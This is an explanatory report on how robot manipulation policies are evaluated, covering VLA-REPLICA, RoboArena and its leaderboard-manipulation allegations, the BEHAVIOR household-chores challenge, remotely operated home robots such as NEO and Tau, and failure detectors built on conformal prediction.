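Few laboratories could repeat TRI's study, which used nine robot stations. In May 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas published *VLA-REPLICA*, which describes a test setup that costs about $1,050 to build. A $200 robot arm sits inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant. As at TRI, operators line up the objects with a reference picture. Someone who had never used the system built the setup within an hour.

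The ten tasks include putting bread on a plate, folding a towel, opening a toy-sized oven and pressing a button a set number of times. Huang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and trained nine policies on all 500. Three learned from scratch and six were pretrained VLAs, including π0.5. The researchers then tested each policy in 150 trials under familiar conditions, with the objects in new positions, and 120 under unfamiliar ones, such as with a yellow plate when the demonstrations used only red and blue. They counted only complete successes.

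The unfamiliar tests leave out the oven and a whiteboard task, so the two published averages cover different tasks. The middle column corrects for this by averaging the familiar results over the same eight tasks:

| Policy | Familiar, all ten tasks | Familiar, same eight tasks | Unfamiliar, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 53% | 56% | 39% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| MolmoAct2 | 39% | 40% | 47% |
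| π0 | 32% | 33% | 30% |
| SmolVLA | 29% | 30% | 27% |
| ACT (from scratch) | 21% | 20% | 8% |

The other three policies managed 13% or less in familiar conditions.

π0.5 came first in familiar conditions and MolmoAct2 in unfamiliar ones, but Huang and colleagues warn that their trials don't establish statistically significant differences between policies. All the policies were poor at counting. No policy succeeded more than 27% of the time on any counting task in unfamiliar conditions. A policy that acts only on the current camera image has no way to know whether it has pressed the button once or twice, and the same weakness could lead a kitchen robot to salt the soup again.

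To check that others could reproduce the results, the researchers had a newcomer build a second rig at another location and ran four of the policies on it. π0.5 succeeded in 54% of the familiar trials there, compared with 53% on the original rig, and the other three policies' averages were within one percentage point of their original scores. Such close agreement is surprising with only 50 trials per policy, and may be because both rigs used the same starting scenes. If so, it shows that people can recreate those scenes accurately, but not that the scores would hold in new ones. Results on individual tasks varied more, with π0.5 stacking blocks successfully 33% of the time on the first rig and 60% on the second.

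The researchers also tested π0.5 without such careful matching. When they moved the camera on the robot's wrist 2 cm to the left, its success rate fell from 100% to 40% at folding a towel, and from 47% to zero at putting blocks in a box. In a home, a bump against a doorframe could easily shift a camera that far. Turning off the light box also lowered π0.5's scores on all three tasks they tried. They ran only 15 trials per task and condition, but the drop in towel folding from 15 successes to 6 is too large to attribute to chance.

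### RoboArena: blind comparisons across laboratories

VLA-REPLICA keeps everything the same so that laboratories can compare results, whereas *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets each tester choose the task and the room. The RoboArena tests took place at seven academic institutions, all using the same model of robot arm on a movable table.

A central server picks two policies at random, and the tester doesn't know which they are. The tester arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. They then score each one's progress from 0 to 100, choose the better one and explain why. Testers often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more confidently.

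To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers build on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, testers should prefer A about 73% of the time. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices, so two policies can be ranked even if they were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same policies. The researchers also added terms for task difficulty, because testers learn little about which policy is better from a task that is too hard for both.

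In the original study, testers made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. They then ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 trials in all, to get a full ranking. The blind comparisons matched this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking came from the same testers, rooms and tasks. Still, the result supports the idea that testing many different tasks is more informative than repeating a few.

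*RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a newer system for testing robots at several sites, notes that RoboArena uses only one type of robot and can't easily isolate the effect of a single change, such as moving a camera.

RoboArena isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks either, which makes blinding even more important. NVIDIA helped develop RoboArena and enters its own models. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence co-wrote the paper, in which a version of the company's π0 model came first.

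Feng (2026), in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, reported the top scores on RoboArena's public leaderboard in early June 2026. On 3 June, the Chinese company Spirit AI announced that its Spirit v1.6 had taken first place with 1,924 points. Two NVIDIA models followed, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 and DreamZero with 1,763. If the points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the 43-point lead means testers would prefer Spirit v1.6 to the runner-up only about 56% of the time.

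Less than two weeks later, Pertsch (2026) announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the organisers had found evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to test policies but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. The organisers now mark models with few trials. The article describes Spirit's position near the top as low-confidence, but doesn't accuse the company of cheating.

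Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking even when the testers are supposed to be blind. Teams can host their own policies, so a team could in principle tell from its server when its policy is running. If testers abandoned half the comparisons that a policy was losing, a policy with a true win rate of 50% would appear to win 67% of the time. That would add about 120 points to its Elo rating, nearly three times Spirit's lead.

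The field has also advanced since June. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines results from several benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). By 23 November, general language models held the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time had risen from 25% to 43% in three months. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

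### Why outside scores are lower than developers' own

Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 put the right unfamiliar object in a drawer 94% of the time. In VLA-REPLICA's unfamiliar conditions, the same model succeeded 39% of the time, and *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists it at 6.9% on a set of difficult simulated tasks. All three figures can be correct, because the tests differ in several ways at once:

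- **Hardware.** Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on robots like those in its training data. VLA-REPLICA uses a cheap arm made of 3D-printed parts and small motors.
- **Fine-tuning.** Huang and colleagues gave every policy the same 500 demonstrations and the same number of training steps. Developers can collect more data and adjust the training until their own model works well. TRI found that details such as how the software rescales data often matter more than the design of the model.
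- **Task choice.** TRI deliberately aimed for tasks with a success rate of about 50%, because policies are hardest to tell apart when they all succeed or all fail. A company has good reason to choose tasks its robot can do.
- **Scoring.** In the simulated test, π0.5 scored 11.4 out of 100 with partial credit, but completed only 6.9% of its trials.

Nobody has changed these one at a time, so how much of the gap each one explains is unknown. The outside scores show that Physical Intelligence's figures are a poor guide to how the model will perform on somebody else's robot, but they don't show that the company exaggerated. A buyer would learn more from a blind test of the chores they want done, on the robot they plan to use.

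Neither VLA-REPLICA nor the original RoboArena study included π*0.6, π0.7 or GEN-1, whose developers report some of the highest success rates. These developers could keep their models secret and still have them tested, since RoboArena allows companies to keep a model on their own servers while outsiders try it.

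## The BEHAVIOR challenge: simulated household chores

The robots in TRI's study, VLA-REPLICA and RoboArena all stayed in one place, but many household chores take a robot from room to room and last several minutes. Researchers at Stanford University run the BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition that tests robots on such chores in simulated houses. The 2025 winner completed the chore in 12% of its attempts. The 2026 winner did so in 48%, with twice as many chores and less time for each.

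### The simulator and the demonstrations

The chores come from a collection of 1,000 everyday activities built for the OmniGibson simulator. According to BEHAVIOR's call for participation, OmniGibson models cloth, liquids, heating and cutting as well as rigid objects, so a simulated robot can fold clothes or pour water. The standard robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with two-fingered grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists.

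The first edition, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), set 50 activities and supplied 10,000 demonstrations, or more than 1,200 hours of teleoperation. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 activities in seven settings, with 20,000 demonstrations averaging about six minutes each. Operators recorded each chore in steps. As Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) explain in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, when an operator failed a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step. The recordings therefore contain almost no mistakes or examples of how to recover from them.

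The objects and the robot's starting position change in the test cases, but the activities and the kinds of object are the same as in the demonstrations. A high score is evidence that a robot can finish long chores in familiar surroundings. It is little evidence of how well the robot would work in new homes, which the π0.5 tests were meant to measure.

### Making popcorn

BEHAVIOR's *Task 40* is to take a bag of popcorn from the kitchen countertop, put it in the microwave and heat it until the popcorn is cooked. People took 1 minute 48 seconds on average. The 2026 rules allow 1.5 times as long, which is 2 minutes 42 seconds, or 4,860 commands at 30 a second.

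According to BEHAVIOR's documentation, each activity has a formal definition in three parts. The first lists the objects, such as the bag and the microwave. The second gives the starting state, with the bag on the countertop. The third gives the conditions that must be true at the end, which here means cooked popcorn inside the bag.

To cook the popcorn, the robot drives to the countertop, grasps the bag, opens the microwave, puts the bag in, shuts the door and presses the button. Then it waits until the simulator registers the popcorn as cooked. The robot gets no credit for opening the microwave unless doing so makes a goal condition true.

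Full success means meeting every goal condition. The organisers rank teams by a partial-credit score, Q, which they define in BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*:

Q = goal conditions met at the end / all goal conditions

If the goal is to put four candles in a basket and the robot puts in three, Q is 0.75 but the attempt is not a full success. A robot that always left out one candle would average 0.75 without ever finishing the job. If the robot knocks a glass off the counter on the way, that does not lower Q unless the goal mentions the glass.

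### Results in 2025 and 2026

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, reproduce the official 2026 ranking. All the results below come from test cases that the organisers kept hidden from the teams:

| Team | Activities | Full success | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (2025, first) | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| Comet (2025, second) | 50 | 11.4% | 0.251 |
| The North Star (2026, first) | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
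| IF1001 (2026, second) | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| Cyber (2026, third) | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| Anyverse (2026, fourth) | 100 | 32.0% | 0.498 |

The 2025 winners were three independent researchers with a total budget of about $13,000. They started from π0.5 and replaced the written instruction with a separate learned code for each of the 50 activities. This works in a competition with a fixed list of chores, but an owner couldn't ask such a robot for anything else. Partial successes made up about half of the team's score. Four of the 18 teams on BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for that year scored zero.

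The improvement in 2026 isn't due to the new activities being easier. The second-placed team (He et al.) reports a full-success rate of 38.1% on the original 50 activities and 43.8% on the new ones, using public test cases. Its policy and the third-placed team's are both world action models, like NVIDIA's GR00T 2.

Public scores can overstate how well a system does on hidden cases. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes the system that came fourth. It fully succeeded on 45.4% of the public cases and 32.0% of the hidden ones. The runner-up did about equally well on both sets (40.9% and 41.2%). A team that chooses between models by their public scores is partly selecting for luck on those cases. This may explain some of Anyverse's drop, though the submitted system may also have differed from the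 published one.

He and colleagues also took the best result for each test case from all their past evaluations, which raised full success to 79.5%. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid teams to submit results assembled this way. Together, versions of the system had solved almost four-fifths of the cases at least once, while a single version solved about two-fifths in one attempt, so much of the remaining problem is consistency.

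### GPT-6 Astra as the controller

The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026 with a larger team. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team gave 14 of the activities to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Astra first practised each activity on training cases. It could save the scene before a difficult step, retry the step and compare its movements with a human demonstration. It kept notes on what worked, and every test attempt began with a copy of that practice session.

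Astra writes short programs that measure where things are and set one goal at a time, such as a gripper position. Conventional control software then moves the joints. On the 14 activities, Astra averaged a Q of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's learned policy. On installing smoke detectors, Astra scored a perfect 1.0 and the policy scored 0.10. The comparison favours Astra because the team had picked activities at which the policy was weak.

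He et al. cite another group, SenseNova, whose Astra system completed 37 of the 100 activities with one attempt at each. An attempt took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. Preparation and the attempt together averaged more than 400 minutes per activity. Astra had difficulty pouring and sometimes knocked objects out of place.

### Why the robots fail

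Larchenko and colleagues labelled the failures of their learned policies on ten activities in both years. The rate of full success on these activities rose from 20% to 36%.

| Cause | Failed attempts, 2025 | Failed attempts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy picking up or placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell over | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

(The fractions arise because the team divided an attempt with several causes equally among them.)

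Clumsiness didn't decline, probably in part because more attempts now last long enough to reach the difficult grasps. Many of the ordering errors occurred because some demonstrations kept recording after the chore was complete, which taught the 2025 policy to stop early. For 2026 the team cut off the ends of those recordings. The robot mostly fell when it squatted to reach the floor or stumbled over something, so a wheeled base didn't prevent the falls.

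Navigation was rarely the problem in 2025. The robot usually drove to the right place, although it occasionally went to the location for a different chore or kept pushing against an obstacle. The locations were the same as in the demonstrations, which makes this result less encouraging.

### Keeping track of progress

During the popcorn task, the robot faces a closed microwave twice, first when it should open the door and later when it should press the button. The camera images are nearly identical, so a policy that uses only the current images can't distinguish the two steps. The same problem occurs in BEHAVIOR's *Task 0*, turning on a radio, because a robot that has just picked the radio up looks much like one that is about to put it back.

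In 2025 Larchenko and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each activity into 5 to 15 stages. The policy estimates the current stage from the images, and the software feeds a stage number back to it as an extra input. Because single estimates are noisy, the software moves forward one stage if at least two of the last three estimates point to the next stage, and goes back one only if all three point to the previous stage. In the radio task, estimates sometimes jumped to stage 9 near the beginning, but this rule kept the robot in stage 2.

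Those stages were equal slices of time, which matched the real steps poorly. On average, only half of the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step. For 2026, the team based the stages on labels of what the operator was doing. Ordering errors roughly halved, though the team didn't test how much of that came from the new stages. When the robot had to box up books, the policy still sometimes reached for the books before positioning the box, even though the tracker had the correct stage.

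He and colleagues give their policy images from one and two seconds earlier, along with an estimate of the task's current stage. They compared the estimate with a simple clock that assumes steady progress. The policy fully succeeded in 26.9% of attempts with the estimate and 25.2% with the clock. With about 1,000 attempts each, a gap that small could easily be chance. The clock is also a crude form of memory, so the comparison doesn't show how a robot without any memory would do.

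They gained more by fine-tuning separate add-ons for groups of activities, which raised full success from 21.3% to 26.9%. Seventeen activities start in the same kitchen, and the policy can mistake one for another. This is less likely with the add-ons, because none of them covers two activities that start in the same room.

### Trying again after a mistake

When a robot misses an object, its gripper closes on nothing. The demonstrations almost never show anyone reopening an empty gripper, so the 2025 policy often got stuck with the gripper closed. The Robot Learning Collective added a rule that opens the gripper if it is fully closed at a stage where no demonstration closes it. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected activities where missed grasps were common. The team says the robot then recovered much as if its training data had included retries.

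A rule like this handles only one kind of mistake. Larchenko and colleagues also tried adding recovery examples to the training data, starting from states in which the policy had failed. For the radio task, success rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. For setting up a coffee station, 70 human corrections raised Q from 0.267 to 0.367, but the gain may be due to chance (p = 0.13). The team couldn't find an efficient way to add such examples for 100 activities.

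Training on many chores helped with recovering from mistakes, even without any examples of recovery. The 2026 policy picked up a beetroot it had dropped and carried on, presumably because so many other chores involve picking things up.

The Anyverse system adds a model that analyzes what went wrong and guides changes to the policy's next attempt. The researchers tested a simpler version on a real robot making pour-over coffee. After failing at one step with the paper filter, the robot completed it in 94 of 100 trials, compared with 14 when the same policy tried again without this guidance. At another filter step, the figures were 82 and 8. These gains are very large but cover only two steps of one task. On the 100 simulated activities, the full system raised success from 40.6% to 45.4%.

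Techniques that work on a few chores may not work on others. In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) used all 100 activities to test earlier proposals for running policies and collecting data, with a model based on the 2025 winner. The benefits did not carry over uniformly.

### Small changes to familiar tests

Larchenko and colleagues' score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test cases, the tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm below its position in every demonstration. The lower position probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation because the other three cases failed too.

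Two 2025 benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, test this weakness by altering LIBERO. The sharp drops that Kadam and Parsa report come from these benchmarks. Success rates fell to 0% in LIBERO-PRO after small shifts in the objects' positions, and to under 30% in LIBERO-Plus with a new camera angle or starting pose.

Rewording the instruction hurt performance less in LIBERO-Plus, largely because the models tended to ignore the instruction. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites LIBERO-Plus and two other studies in which policies made similar movements even with the camera images completely masked, a sign that they had memorised the movements.

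Newer models handle these changes better. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents VLAct, which succeeds 82.6% of the time on LIBERO-Plus. That figure is an average over all the types of change, so VLAct may still be weak on one of them. It completes only 7.6% of tasks on RoboDojo, a newer benchmark that also tests memory, precision and long tasks, but still ranked sixth among 35 policies.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in π0.5. They fine-tuned it on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 unseen ones. Thirteen of the unseen tasks shared some objects or movements with the training tasks, and the other ten shared neither. They ran 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds, 5,125 in total.

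To find out which parts of an image the policy relied on, they blurred random patches and measured how much its planned movement changed. They then computed

N = influential patches on irrelevant background / all influential patches

where the irrelevant background includes walls, shadows and objects that have nothing to do with the task. N had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the policy tended to fail on tasks where it relied on the background. That was the strongest of the five correlations they computed, each with a different cutoff for "influential". Unfamiliar tasks might also raise N and lower success independently, so the result doesn't prove that the background caused the failures. It does offer a way to spot a policy that is likely to fail before anyone puts it in a kitchen.

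### How far simulation predicts real performance

Goldberg's objection that simulators get friction and tiny deformations wrong applies strongly to chores. OmniGibson includes cloth and liquids, but a simulated towel may slide or crumple differently from a real one, and clumsy handling is already the most common cause of failure.

Simulated sensors are also unrealistically accurate. Astra located objects using depth images with a maximum error of about a thousandth of a millimetre. Real depth cameras are often wrong by millimetres, and by much more on clear glass. Larchenko and colleagues found that positions estimated from ordinary images were off by centimetres and caused missed grasps. Astra's results therefore depend heavily on accurate depth.

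The simulation also pauses while the controller computes, whereas in a real kitchen a pan would keep heating. The 2026 rules allow one second of computing for each simulated thirtieth of a second, so a system can run up to 30 times slower than real time. At that limit, the longest activity would take almost 11 hours to run about 22 minutes of simulated time.

The evidence on whether simulated scores predict real ones is mixed. AnyRank found only a weak relationship between the two across large, varied sets of tasks. A model's scores can also differ widely between two simulated benchmarks. VLAct succeeds 92.5% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of short two-armed tasks, but 7.6% of the time on RoboDojo. Anyverse's policy without the correction system scored 94% on RoboTwin but 58% on 12 real tabletop tasks in household settings.

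Simulation may be better at showing which of two very different policies is ahead. In the real tabletop tests, π0.5 managed 27%, less than half the Anyverse policy's rate. On the public BEHAVIOR cases for 50 activities, specialised versions of the Anyverse policy had a Q of 0.576, while the π0.5-based winner of 2025 had 0.261. The Anyverse policy led in both, but this is one comparison by its own developers, with different versions of both models and different editions of the challenge. It doesn't show that simulated rankings are reliable when two teams are a few points apart.

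## NEO and Tau: home robots with remote operators

The winner of the 2026 BEHAVIOR challenge finished just under half of its simulated chores. A company can put a robot that unreliable into a real home if a person is available to do whatever it can't. That person may work from an office, looking through the robot's cameras, or stand beside it. Customers can get help with chores long before robots can do them alone, and the company collects recordings from real homes. But it is hard to tell how much of the work the robot does, and a stranger can look around the house.

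### What 1X promises for NEO

The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a 30 kg humanoid with a soft body, on 28 October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists a price of $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month by subscription with later delivery. Buyers first pay a refundable $200 deposit.

According to the launch statement, NEO can open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day. Jang and colleagues also describe it folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying up at the press of a button. The order page, 1X's *NEO*, offers only "basic autonomy" on arrival and gives laundry as its example of a job for a remote expert. Someone who read only the launch statement could easily expect NEO to fold laundry on its own.

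For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner books a session with a 1X employee. At the agreed time, the employee puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through NEO's cameras and guides it through the job. The rings around NEO's ears change colour while the employee is in control, according to TechSpot, and the owner decides when the employee may take over and what they may do. Appointments work well for chores that can wait, such as laundry, but are less useful when NEO gets stuck halfway through a job.

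Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch. It fetched water from a fridge and loaded a dishwasher, both very slowly, and Fortune (2025) reported that a person controlled it for every task. The test used an early version, so it doesn't show what a NEO built a year later can do, but 1X was already taking deposits.

It is unclear how many NEOs, if any, had reached paying customers by early December 2026. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported in May that production was under way at a factory in Hayward, California, and that 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO in American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling it at first. In August, CBS News' *Are humanoid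 robots ready to scrub your kitchen* included NEO among humanoids that companies were "starting to roll out", which could mean either delivering them or preparing to. Deliveries can't be estimated from orders, because 1X took orders partly to plan production. 1X's *NEO Factory* explains that the company wanted to find out how many people would like a NEO and where they live.

### Tau's cleaners in San Francisco

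Tau Robotics sells cleaning sessions instead of robots. It opened its service to the public in late July 2026 as a pilot for up to 1,000 households in San Francisco. Customers need an invitation and pay $30 for an hour with one robot. The humanoids vacuum, wipe counters, scrub toilets, clear clutter and take out the rubbish. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) reported that Tau had eight robots in August and was using most of them for development.

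The pilot has grown slowly. It had reached more than 50 homes after about a month (Min, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, 2026), and Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings by early November (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco*, 2026). The company aims to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027.

One trained operator controls each robot throughout the visit. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told KTVU that the operator and AI control the robot jointly. The AI handles balance and the motors, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. People mostly decide where the robot goes and what it does there. "It doesn't know where to vacuum," Koch told CBS News in August, and it couldn't climb stairs by itself. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot copies the operator's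 movements.

In November, Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. The robot may have improved since August, or she may have meant that it covers the floor alone once a person has driven it to the right room.

The magazine's reporter booked a cleaning without mentioning being a journalist, so Tau had no reason to prepare specially. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Tau didn't charge for the visit and offered another, which went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. A person controlled the robot on both visits, so a better control policy alone wouldn't have prevented all of these problems.

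### A robot with a supervisor in Beijing

The Chinese company X Square Robot sends a person along with its robot. It runs a cleaning service in Beijing and Shenzhen with 58.com, a platform for hiring domestic workers. Three hours cost about 149 yuan ($22), roughly what an ordinary cleaner on the platform costs.

AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes an AI-operated wheeled robot working in a Beijing flat alongside a human cleaner, Lin Meiqiong. An engineer helped the robot through the door. It picked up rubbish and folded clothes, taking several minutes to fold a pair of trousers, while Lin scrubbed the floor and cleaned the kitchen. Lin said the robot had "reduced the workload a bit".

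A reporter for the financial news service Yicai also booked a visit. Hu (2026), in *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, writes that the robot took about six minutes to arrange four books and seemed to have trouble when something unexpected happened. It can't sweep or mop. Many customers wanted to film it or show it to their children. The supervisor told Yicai in May that the service had received more than 400 orders, while AFP reported in June that about 200 households had booked it. The figures may differ because a household can order twice or cancel.

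A supervisor in the room can pick up a dropped sock or press the emergency stop even if the internet is down. But the company pays the supervisor for three hours on top of the cleaner's wages, so the service can hardly make money at this price. AFP calls such services "largely a data-gathering exercise". X Square's supervisor told Yicai that recordings from homes are worth more than those from factories because every home is different.

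### What a demonstration video leaves out

X counted nearly 30 million views of 1X's launch video, according to Gizmodo's *Neo wants to usher in the era of robotics slop*. Stern's review then revealed that a person had been steering the robot in the Journal's test.

A video of a robot steered by a person is good evidence of what its body can do. If NEO loads a dishwasher under remote control, its arms can reach the rack and its hands can hold a plate. But the operator recognised the plate, decided where it goes and corrected the grip when it slipped. Learned policies fail at these things, so the video shows almost nothing about whether NEO could load the dishwasher without an operator.

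A label such as "AI-assisted" gives little idea of how much the AI does. Koch's description of joint control would be true whether the AI only kept the robot upright or did everything except the stairs. Even a video of a fully autonomous robot may show only the company's best attempt. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* warns that robots may seem to have mastered a task in a demonstration but still do it unreliably in use. Its 2026 review found that robot navigation is already in commercial use, but most household tasks have not reached that stage.

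*Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid made by the Wuhan company Hubei Giga World Robot. The robot makes the bed, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, cleans the toilet, hangs out laundry and feeds the fish. Ye Yun, a company vice-president, said it does such work independently. The company planned to lend 100 robots to ordinary households, starting in the third quarter of 2026. The trial would provide far better evidence than the video if it goes ahead and the company publishes the failures.

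Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* lists some facts that a buyer of Tau's service still lacks, including how long jobs take, which tasks the robot refuses and how often operators step in. For any home robot, a buyer would want to know:

- which chores it finishes with nobody connected, and its success rate in homes it hasn't worked in before;
- how many times an hour a person takes over, and for how long;
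- how long each chore takes, without speeding up the video;
- what the robot does if no operator is free or the connection fails; and
- what happens to the recordings.

The count and the length of takeovers both matter, as Weave's figure of 92% autonomy showed.

### How a robot can ask for help

An operator who watches one robot all the time can usually see when it has a problem, but nobody can watch ten robots that closely, so each robot's software has to detect problems and alert the operator.

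*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early method for handling unclear instructions. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot goes ahead if only one step is plausible and asks for help if several are.

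The difficulty is deciding what counts as plausible, because language models are often too confident. Ren and colleagues set the cutoff with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. For each of n examples, the software computes a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right answer

A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one with rank k as the threshold:

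k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the error rate the designers will accept. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave it 0.93, only that option would remain and the robot would act at once.

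The method works because, if a new request comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them all. The right answer survives the cutoff if the score ranks in the first 90, which has at least a 90% chance of happening. So if people always answer the robot's questions correctly, it will choose the right step at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the language model judges its own confidence badly, but the robot will then ask more often.

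The 90% is an average over many possible sets of examples. With one particular set of 99, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. α = 0.1 requires at least nine examples, because with eight the formula gives rank 9, which doesn't exist. The guarantee covers only the choice of step, so a robot that correctly chooses the plastic bowl can still drop it.

### Detecting a failure in progress

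*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for failures of movement. A VLA's internal numbers contain information about whether an attempt is going well, and the pattern is similar across tasks. Gu and colleagues trained a small network on successful and failed attempts to turn these numbers into a failure score, which it updates throughout the attempt. They tested it on tasks that were not in its training data, using OpenVLA and two versions of π0, in simulation and on real robots. The detector gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning among the methods they compared.

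Conformal prediction sets how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. The threshold changes during an attempt, because a score that is normal while the robot reaches for a cup may be worrying once the robot should be holding it. The threshold is based on examples of successful attempts, so with α = 0.1 the method guarantees that, on average, at most 10% of successful attempts set off a false alarm.

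Limiting false alarms to 10% doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that produced random scores would also meet that limit, but it would miss 90% of failures. A company could limit the share of missed failures by setting the threshold from failed attempts instead. To do so, the company would need to collect dozens of failures of the kinds that happen in homes, including broken glasses.

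*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method, FIPER, that needs no examples of failure. It checks how unfamiliar the camera images are to the policy and how much the policy's possible next movements vary. It raises an alarm only when both measures pass their thresholds over a short period. An unfamiliar sofa wouldn't trigger it if the policy still produced consistent movements. In tests across five simulated and real settings, it distinguished failures from harmless novelty better than earlier methods.

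### Why a new home can break the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the examples. If a company collects its 99 attempts in its own test apartments, a customer's kitchen is a different source. Darker rooms might raise the scores, so that 40% of successful attempts set off the alarm instead of 10%, and the operators would get more alarms than they could handle.

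A failure is worse when the policy's internal numbers look normal, as they may if the robot drives into a glass table that its cameras barely register. SAFE relies on those numbers to detect failures, so it may well miss such failures.

Collecting more attempts in the same few homes doesn't solve this. A company would do better to use one or two attempts from each of several hundred homes. The guarantee would then apply to an average home of that kind, though it could still be badly wrong in a particular one. The company could also recalibrate in each customer's home, but it would need at least nine successful attempts there and would have to recalibrate again whenever it updated the policy.

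### How many robots one operator can cover

If robots need help 8% of the time, one operator can cover at most 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 of them. Reaching that number would require each robot to get stuck just as the operator finished helping another.

In practice, robots sometimes need help at the same time, and some have to wait. The table shows a standard queueing calculation. It assumes that robots get stuck at random, on average about 11.5 minutes after their last problem, and that each problem takes an average of one minute to fix.

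| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 46% | 33 seconds |
| 9 | 66% | 1 minute 8 seconds |
| 12 | 82% | 2 minutes 7 seconds |

With 12 robots per operator, a robot waits on average twice as long as the repair takes. A two-minute wait matters little if the robot is holding a towel, but a great deal if it has left a tap running. A company that wants quick responses might assign five or six robots to each operator, or let any operator take any request.

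The calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, an operator who connects to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to look around before doing anything. If that adds 30 seconds to each one-minute repair, the maximum falls from 12.5 robots to fewer than nine. Second, requests cluster. Many customers want their homes clean on Saturday morning, and a faulty software update could make every robot get stuck on the same day.

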